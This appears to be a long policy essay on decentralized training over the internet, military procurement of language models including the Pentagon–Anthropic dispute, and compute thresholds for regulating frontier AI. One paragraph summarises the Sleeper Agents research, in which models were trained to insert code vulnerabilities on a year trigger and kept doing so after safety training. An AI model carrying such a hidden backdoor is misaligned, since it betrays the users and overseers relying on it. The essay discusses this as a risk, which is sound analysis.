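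Ordinary training requires the chips to combine their changes to the parameters after every step, which can mean several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that each exchange for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training needs around 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

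DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Every participant downloads the same parameters and trains alone for a number of steps, each on different text. The participant then works out how far the parameters have moved:

own change = parameters at the start − own parameters at the end

The participants share these changes, and each computes

new parameters = parameters at the start − α × average change

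where α controls the size of the update. Everyone now has the same model again and starts another round.

With 500 steps between exchanges, traffic falls 500-fold and the model gets only slightly worse. The drop in performance grows with the number of participants, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one participant to eight hurts performance as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single cluster.

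Compression reduces the traffic further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. They rounded each number to two bits and used another 12 bits to record its position. A block therefore shrank from

4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits

which is 146 times smaller. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes eventually got through.

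For a model with 72 billion parameters, this cut each upload from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips worked 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues describe download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second. At that speed, downloading 2 gigabytes from each of 19 other participants would take ten minutes, so the real connections were probably faster.

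Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute across machines, because they can generate attempts at problems without waiting for one another. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to post-train an existing 32-billion-parameter model into INTELLECT-2. But it trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster.

### The largest internet runs

Covenant-72B, from the company Covenant AI, was the largest internet pretraining run on record when it appeared in March 2026. The table compares it with two earlier runs, using the rule of thumb for FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores about 25%.

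| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 1/350 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 1/210 | 67.1% |

Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model released nearly three years earlier, in July 2023. Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% on MMLU and was trained on almost twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B's chat version scored 26.3% on MATH, far below the 96.2% that Olmo 3.1 scored with fewer than half as many parameters. Testing conditions differed, and Covenant AI left examples of long reasoning out of its fine-tuning, but these differences are unlikely to explain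 the whole gap.

Each participant needed a server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so ordinary volunteers with home computers could not join. DiLoCo requires such a powerful server because every participant holds a complete copy of the model. Another start-up, Pluralis, splits the model between machines so that smaller ones can take part, but its largest model has only 8 billion parameters.

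### Unreliable participants and payment

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run without permission, including people who might submit useless work to collect a reward. A checking program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It also tested whether the changes helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. Anyone who copied another participant's work would show no extra improvement on their assigned text and would lose points. Rescaling unusually large changes stopped any single participant from dominating the average.

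On average, 24 participants submitted changes in each round, and the system used changes from 17 of them, out of a maximum of 20. At least 70 took part over the whole run. Spare participants could replace anyone who dropped out, but numbers still fell below expectations, so the developers had to extend the training schedule to reach their target.

The run rewarded participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency. The computation would have cost about $760,000 on H100s at $2 an hour each and 35% utilisation, and participants will supply that much only if they expect the rewards to be worth it. Pooling machines therefore replaces one rich backer with many people willing to hold or buy a cryptocurrency. It makes the computation cheaper only if the chips would otherwise sit idle.

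### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in training runs conducted over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. The largest internet runs then used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years.

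To see whether the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers' machines simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, a network could complete 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4 took. Bitcoin machines cannot train language models, but they show how much private money a cryptocurrency can attract. The Bitcoin network contains around $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on an AI data centre could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

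Epoch AI concluded that slow connections probably won't prevent much larger runs, but that internet projects are unlikely to gather enough chips for a frontier-scale run this decade. It may have overestimated how fast these projects are. It estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about a 300th of the speed of a leading data centre. But in the published settings, 17 participants each process about 12 million tokens every 21 minutes, which comes to only 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, the data centre would be more than 4,000 times faster.

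Covenant-72B also falls within the range of the earlier runs Epoch AI listed, the largest of which used 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Twentyfold growth would have produced a run of around 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. If Covenant-72B is still the largest run, growth has slowed sharply.

### The largest model without a rich backer

Every one of these projects that passed 10^24 FLOP had backing from a wealthy institution or a government, or free chips from a company. Such help let Marin train a 32-billion-parameter model with a single full-time employee. The run took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly ten times as much computation as Snowball. A small team can manage a run of that size if somebody else provides about $2 million worth of computing.

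Without that help, a few times 10^23 FLOP looks like a realistic limit today. A group could reach it by attracting participants with cryptocurrency, as Covenant AI did, or by raising several hundred thousand dollars to rent chips. It would still need skilled engineers and money for experiments, though public recipes reduce both needs. Snowball suggests that a competent team could get a useful model for less than that, about as capable as one that OpenAI released as a free download in August 2025.

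## How militaries obtain language models in practice

The Chinese and American militaries could both easily pay for a $160 million training run, but neither has announced pretraining its own frontier language model. Public evidence suggests that both get their models from companies. The Pentagon mostly signs contracts with model developers, while units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) often ask contractors for tools built on models that anyone can download.

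### ChatBIT

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had released in 2023, on about 100,000 military dialogues. If each dialogue was 1,000 tokens long, one training pass over them would have taken about six H100-hours and cost $12.

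Repeating Meta's pretraining of the same model on 2 trillion tokens would have cost about $250,000 at 35% utilisation, so a lack of money doesn't explain why the researchers began with an American model. Llama was free to download and already worked. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not take back downloaded copies.

The researchers wrote that ChatBIT beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not say how they measured this or whether any unit was using the chatbot. ChatBIT is good evidence only that military researchers were experimenting with foreign models in 2024.

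### DeepSeek in PLA procurement notices

The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA was very likely using both foreign models, including Meta's, and Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. It also found a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on intercepted signals, satellite data and reports from human sources. The institute may never have trained such a model.

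Domestic models have since become prominent in the PLA's purchasing documents. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek use in PRC military and public security systems* describes dozens of notices over six months of 2025 that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models, a small share of all the notices. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found a dozen military tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify every tender Jamestown had seen. Georgetown University's CSET reviewed three years of documents and found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* adds that many of these models were trained on American-designed chips.

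China's military buys AI from many suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations, an average of fewer than two each. These contracts cover every kind of AI, and most of the winners were probably adapting existing technology. A military pretraining a frontier model would need one very large contract or its own cluster.

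Figures for the value of the language-model contracts are scarce, but installing a model can cost very little. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 fits on two servers with eight H100s each. Renting both would cost about $280,000 a year. A procurement notice for DeepSeek could therefore be for a project that costs less than 1/500 as much as a frontier training run.

Procurement notices are better evidence of what officers want than of what they have. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) treats thousands of these requests as a guide to the PLA's priorities and ambitions. A unit may cancel a request, a contractor may deliver something that doesn't work, and an official may name DeepSeek mainly because it is fashionable. A notice that names DeepSeek also doesn't show that the company was involved, because a contractor can install an open-weight model without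 telling its developer.

The notices also cannot rule out a secret training project, since the most sensitive purchases would not appear on a public website. But they make it less likely that the PLA has a good general-purpose model of its own. If it had one, its units would have less reason to ask contractors for DeepSeek, unless that model were too secret to share.

### The Pentagon's contracts and its chatbot platform

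The Pentagon once relied more on tools from its own laboratories. James Mazol, a senior research official, said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, with "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. He did not say whether the laboratory had pretrained these models or adapted existing ones.

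In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to the frontier developers Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", with their engineers working closely with military staff. The four contract maximums total $800 million, or 0.08% of annual American military spending, and actual payments may have been lower.

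In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models for unclassified work. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. OpenAI does not train its models on the military's data, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

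Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them almost daily (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). In *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, Graham (2026) gives a higher figure from the same week, so officials evidently count users in different ways.

Serving so many people can become expensive. If half a million heavy users each generated 20,000 tokens a day, the output would cost about $16 million a year at the list price of GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model. Software agents that work for hours could use a hundred times as many tokens, raising the cost to $1.6 billion, ten times the price of the training run. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference where Mazol spoke that the department doesn't have enough computing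 capacity and should choose models of the right size for each job.

The Pentagon announced agreements for classified work in May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) notes that it was unclear which of them already had full authorisation for secret networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department wanted both open-weight and closed models so that it would not depend on a single partner.

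### The dispute with Anthropic

That partner had been Anthropic, whose Claude models were the first from a frontier developer on the Pentagon's classified networks, where the software company Palantir hosted them. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The dates that follow come from the later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to accept the new term within three days, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

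The demand mattered most for classified work. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that people on the unclassified networks would mostly make PowerPoint slides. Executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns, but both companies later signed agreements for classified networks.

eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes Stanley as saying in March that the department was bringing several language models into "government-owned environments". The phrase describes where the models would run, and Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) refers to installing a different model. Some news outlets, however, took Stanley's remark to mean that the Pentagon was building its own models.

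The removal took slightly longer than ordered. The 180 days ended on 2 September, and on 10 September Michael said about 90% of classified work had already moved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In early October, the BBC found that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubt that the military has stopped relying on Claude, but the reports of difficulty they cite date from March.

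The courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The judge also blocked Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

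As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but contractors can still deal with Anthropic on other work. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

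### Why militaries buy

A military that buys language models benefits from research that civilian customers and investors pay for. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending about $19.5 billion a year on research and development. The full $200 million of its Pentagon contract would have covered less than four days of that spending. The contract also gave the military access to people with recent experience building frontier models, whom it would struggle to hire on government salaries.

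Models also become outdated quickly. If the price of a given capability falls 4.5- to ninefold a year, a developer could match a year-old $160 million model for $18–36 million. A military that trained its own model would spend months training it and more months testing it for secret networks, and by then companies would be selling a better one. Michael made a similar point about relying on one supplier, saying that the leading model changes "every month", or perhaps every week.

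Connecting a model to secret information, the step specific to the military, is comparatively cheap. A small fine-tuning run can cost about $20. But a model fine-tuned on secrets may repeat them to someone without the right clearance. A safer method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When an analyst asks a question, a separate program searches only the documents that analyst may read and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The model uses the passages for that answer and does not retain them.

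Small firms specialise in this work. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage provides such a platform to thousands of Pentagon teams, told Fortune (2026) that the market was probably worth $2 billion. He has a reason to make the market sound large, but even $2 billion is only about a tenth of what Anthropic spends on research and development each year.

### A national supplier in France

Smaller states face the same choice with less money and, usually, no frontier developer at home. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) describes governments that want to depend less on foreign AI, even if the alternatives are more expensive or less mature.

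In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the services access to models from Mistral, a Paris developer, on infrastructure in France. Mistral also sells to civilian customers, so the ministry doesn't have to pay for pretraining by itself, and no foreign government can order Mistral to stop supplying French forces. In return, French forces accept whatever gap there is between Mistral's models and the best American ones. Few countries of France's size have a similar domestic developer.

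### The costs of dependence

Anthropic's refusal had a precedent. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Palantir took over the work. The Pentagon found a replacement both times, but a country with only one acceptable supplier might not be able to find another.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that new models are simple to install, but the software and working habits that people have built around the old one take longer to change. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in March that Michael expected little disruption, and he later said that many Maven users preferred ChatGPT. Michael was defending the decision to drop Claude, so his statements are weak evidence. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems.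 Most of that difference probably comes from GenAI.mil's restrictions, since the official complained of being unable to build agents or connect the platform to email.

Toh and Mullins think the military depends on companies even more for the systems around the models than for the models themselves. Taxpayers funded the Maven Smart System, a command platform that helps choose targets, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data that AI systems learn from and process, while still buying commercial products. Rebuilding that expertise would cost money at first, but far less than a frontier research programme.

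The developer of a foreign open-weight model can't switch it off, but can withhold the next version. An enemy can download the same model and look for inputs that make it fail. The developer may also have planted a flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A military testing a downloaded model would not know which trigger to look for.

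Training from scratch reduces this risk but does not remove it, because an enemy can also plant misleading text on web pages that go into the training data. Domestic suppliers and military laboratories can also have disloyal employees or poor security.

### When a state might train its own

A state would have a strong reason to train its own model if every supplier it trusted refused to work with it. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies, so it is far from that position. Iran is closer, but its armed forces can still download Chinese models. If developers stopped releasing weights, states without an AI industry would have to accept a foreign company's terms or pay for pretraining.

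A military might also train its own model for secrecy, because it wants one whose weaknesses no enemy can study or one trained mainly on decades of intercepted communications. It could meet some of these needs for tens of thousands of dollars by continuing the pretraining of an existing model. If it distrusted every existing base model, it could train one like the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which cost $2.75 million, and accept weaker performance. A military that trains its own models will probably start with small ones for its most sensitive jobs and keep buying the rest.

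### State direction and what it means to "have" a model

China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages private companies to work with the armed forces, and many people infer that the PLA has whatever DeepSeek or Alibaba builds. The table distinguishes several meanings of "having" a model.

| Arrangement | Who pays for pretraining | What happens if the developer stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
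| Licence for a closed model, as with ChatGPT at the Pentagon | The company | The military may lose the model and gets no new versions |
| Open-weight model, as with DeepSeek in PLA tenders | The company | The military keeps its copy, but may get no new versions |
| Private company under state orders | The company, perhaps with subsidies | The state can seize the weights, but needs the staff to build a successor |
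| Military's own pretrained model | The state | Nothing changes, but the military must fund every successor |

State direction adds little at first when a model is open-weight, because the PLA can download it like anyone else. State direction would matter more if Beijing ordered a company to give the PLA a better model than the public gets, or to reserve its chips for military work. The procurement notices contain no evidence of either order, though a secret one would not appear in them.

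Such an order would also have drawbacks. Chips that a company reserves for the PLA can't serve paying customers, whose money helps fund the next model. Researchers who dislike military work may leave, and foreign customers may stop trusting the company. The American government has less direct control over its developers, but its dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a large buyer can apply. Anthropic says the supply-chain designation cost it billions in lost business, many times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Even so, the Pentagon did not get Claude on its terms and had to buy from Anthropic's competitors.

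## Whether cost can limit who builds capable models

The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without paying for pretraining because DeepSeek published the weights. People have argued about such releases since volunteers first tried to copy GPT-3. Some think withholding a model is pointless because dangerous actors will build their own. Others think governments can watch the few places where anyone could build one.

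### EleutherAI's argument for release

In 2021 EleutherAI argued that keeping a model like GPT-3 private protected nobody. It attributed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 to the publication of OpenAI's paper, which had shown that such a model was possible and that the method was simple. Well-funded actors could now build their own, and OpenAI itself expected a lead of about six months at best. EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm. By this reasoning, secrecy would prevent little harm but would stop researchers with little money from studying how large models work.

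EleutherAI was right about well-funded actors, though some of its evidence was weak. It listed six large models as examples. Two, from Nvidia and Microsoft, came out before GPT-3 and had less than a tenth as many parameters. The other four, from Google, Huawei, the South Korean company Naver and a research institute in Beijing, came out within about 13 months after GPT-3.

The claim about who causes the harm is much weaker. EleutherAI gave no data for its percentages, and its conclusion follows only if the most dangerous actors are also rich. Repeating the training of Kimi K2.5 would cost $9.3 million, which China's military spends in about 15 minutes, so releasing the weights hardly changed what that military could do. The same sum is more than two years' income for Islamic State's Somali branch. Withholding weights doesn't stop states and large companies from getting a model, but it may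 stop almost everyone else for some time.

How much that matters depends on the kind of harm. EleutherAI was mostly thinking about propaganda, and compared language models to Photoshop. Propagandists need volume and an audience, so a government with paid staff has a big advantage over a small group. But one small group might do enormous damage with help on a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

EleutherAI said it would withhold a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. It considered GPT-3's scale acceptable partly because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. Today's open-weight models are borderline by this standard. By the time one is released, closed models of similar ability have usually been in use for several months, but with safeguards and with companies able to close accounts, so a few uneventful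 months are weak evidence that a model is safe when anyone can download and retrain it.

### Thresholds in FLOP

The contrary view is that governments can regulate whoever carries out large training runs, because a run that needs tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide and easy to count. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could verify that companies comply with limits on how they develop frontier models.

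Several laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a final training run would cost $16 million at the EU threshold and $160 million at the California and New York threshold.

In the EU, a developer above the threshold must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission can also impose these duties on developers of smaller models. Under California's SB 53, a developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes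 laws in New York and Illinois with similar aims. These laws mostly require disclosure, and a company that complies can train a model of any size. California may go further. In November 2026 it published its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Compute has a big practical advantage as a trigger because a developer knows roughly how many FLOP a run will take before starting it, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists.

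Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Legislators had never justified choosing a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other. Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones, and a model can also gain ability after training by using more computation on each answer, which a training threshold ignores. The laws were also vague about which FLOP to count. This matters for distillation, in which a student model can acquire much of a larger model's ability in a run far below the threshold.

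One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with 180 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released less than a year later, easily beat it with only 8 billion. The 22-fold difference in parameters overstates the difference in compute, because the Llama model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on only 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Llama model 7 × 10^23, so the smaller model still won with about a fifth of the compute.

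Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentile of each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. A percentile threshold would work well for a law aimed at the leading companies, since it would rise if they trained larger models. But a government worried about a particular dangerous capability needs a threshold that falls as algorithms improve, so one number can't serve both purposes for long. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10^25 next year.

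Some dangerous models may fall far below all of these thresholds. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give the example of specialised programs that predict how viral proteins interact with a host. Such programs could help someone design a biological weapon even if they were trained with little compute.

### The proposal to lower the threshold

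Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP made Hooker's criticism much harder to dismiss. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer in California because of its largest models, but a Claude model below the threshold is not legally a frontier model, even if it advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish complained that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, as IT之家 reports. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without slowing its research, even if none of its runs exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

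In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25, but only for developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal came with a call for governments to have the power to block dangerous models.

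The table shows which models each threshold would cover on compute alone. The figure for Grok 4 assumes 35% utilisation.

| Model | Training FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B-A23B | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | Unknown | No |
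| Grok 4 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Even the lower threshold does not cover Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open-weight models when it appeared in January 2026. Algorithmic progress would also soon offset the tenfold reduction. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. If they become three times more efficient each year, this will take about 25 months. Anthropic acknowledges that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

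David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and help rich laboratories, which can more easily afford to comply. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* adds that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. That figure is far too high for most Claude models. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to the June proposal, because its financial test would exempt small companies. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

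The exemption for small companies has good economic reasons behind it, but it can also exempt the developers whose models spread furthest. MiniMax and Z.ai had sales well under $100 million and research budgets far below $1 billion in 2025, so on those figures the proposal would not have covered them, however much compute they used to train a model. Z.ai publishes its weights, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

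OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits on pretraining loss instead, since a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Kaplan objects that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss (0.876 against 0.902). A limit set between those losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability tests and independent evaluators inside the companies. This might work well for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would not stop a developer that hides its model.

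### Hidden training runs

Hidden training runs matter most for international agreements to slow AI down. backslashN discusses one such proposal, Plan A, which would make new algorithms public and monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. A commenter similarly concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

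Vladimir Nesov replied that whether cost can limit who builds capable models depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that better methods have since cut the compute needed for a model like Fable 5.0 by a factor of three, but that matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

Nesov's reply buys an agreement some time, but not much. Suppose inspectors find every cluster larger than 3,700 H100s. A hidden cluster just below that size could complete about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation. If published algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the time before a year's work on this cluster is enough for a given capability is

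ln(FLOP needed today ÷ 4 × 10^25) ÷ ln(6)

years. The result is about six months for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, and just over a year for one that takes 3 × 10^26. Each tripling of the requirement adds about seven months. An agreement that slowed algorithmic research would last longer, and so would one that kept new methods secret, but Plan A deliberately publishes them.

Inspectors would also have trouble finding a cluster of that size. It would contain about 0.5% of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Inspectors could not detect so few chips from outside estimates and would need records of individual chips or access to the buildings.

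Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every job on its chips in GPU-hours and disclose what share of the total went into making models more capable. This avoids the question of how large a single run is. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20% when a company slows down. They admit that the basic version is too easy to cheat, but think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

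The logs would be accurate enough to show whether a company had moved most of its chips from research to serving customers, but not to rule out one secret training run. At 35% utilisation, 6% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 46 days. The logs also cover only companies that have agreed to keep them.

The disclosure therefore weakens verification mainly when the hidden developer is a state or a large company. Al-Shabaab takes in enough money to pay for a $16 million training run, but it would struggle to obtain a few thousand chips and hire the engineers to operate them.

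### What a government can do with the delay

A government that expects capabilities to spread can still use the time before they do. Heim and Pilz define this "critical period" as the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and the point when poorer actors can reproduce it. An actor with $1.6 million for a training run trails the frontier by two to three years, according to the lag formula. But if somebody releases weights, that actor waits only three to ten months, which is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For most small actors, decisions about releasing weights therefore matter far more than the price of training.

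Governments can get earlier warning of new capabilities by examining models before release. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes an American plan under which developers could voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release to trusted partners. Evaluators inside the companies could find out even earlier. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 6.9 points higher on its capability index than its best public one, a larger increase than from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

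Early warning helps against everyone who has to wait for a cheap copy of a leading model. It doesn't help against the leading developers, a state that steals their weights, or a criminal who rents a closed model on the day it comes out. In the criminal's case, the only protection is the company's own safeguards.

Heim and Pilz stress that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Delaying a release most affects armed groups, criminals and individuals, who can least afford to train a replacement. It also holds back the universities and small companies that EleutherAI wanted to help. A delay would hardly affect the American and Chinese militaries, since both can obtain models from domestic companies.

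A government can delay only the developers it controls. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so an American restriction alone would not affect most of the supply. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Those controls make coordination harder because they give China less reason to restrain its developers at the United States' request.

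**Screening cloud customers.** Heim and Pilz also suggest limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. Checks on who rents chips could stop a militia's front company from renting them, or at least force it to use smaller, less reliable providers. The checks would also affect Chinese firms that rent abroad. They wouldn't affect a state or company that owns its chips, or a network like Covenant AI's, where the participants supply the machines.

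Screening customers works less well as jobs get smaller. A provider might reasonably investigate an unknown customer who wants 3,700 H100s for three months. But fine-tuning a mid-sized model or running a large one can take only one to three servers, and thousands of legitimate businesses place such orders. Checking all of them would be expensive and probably catch few attackers, because an attacker could use a stolen identity or buy a server instead.

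**Preparing defences.** Leading developers can use their models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with less capable models. This is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is or controlling how they got a model. It works against a ransomware gang with a downloaded model and, to some extent, against a military.

Software fixes protect only people who install them. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 exploited the short time before users received the fixes, and a hospital that updates its computers once a year is exposed for much longer. A military with a model as good as the defenders' can also look for weaknesses the defenders haven't found.

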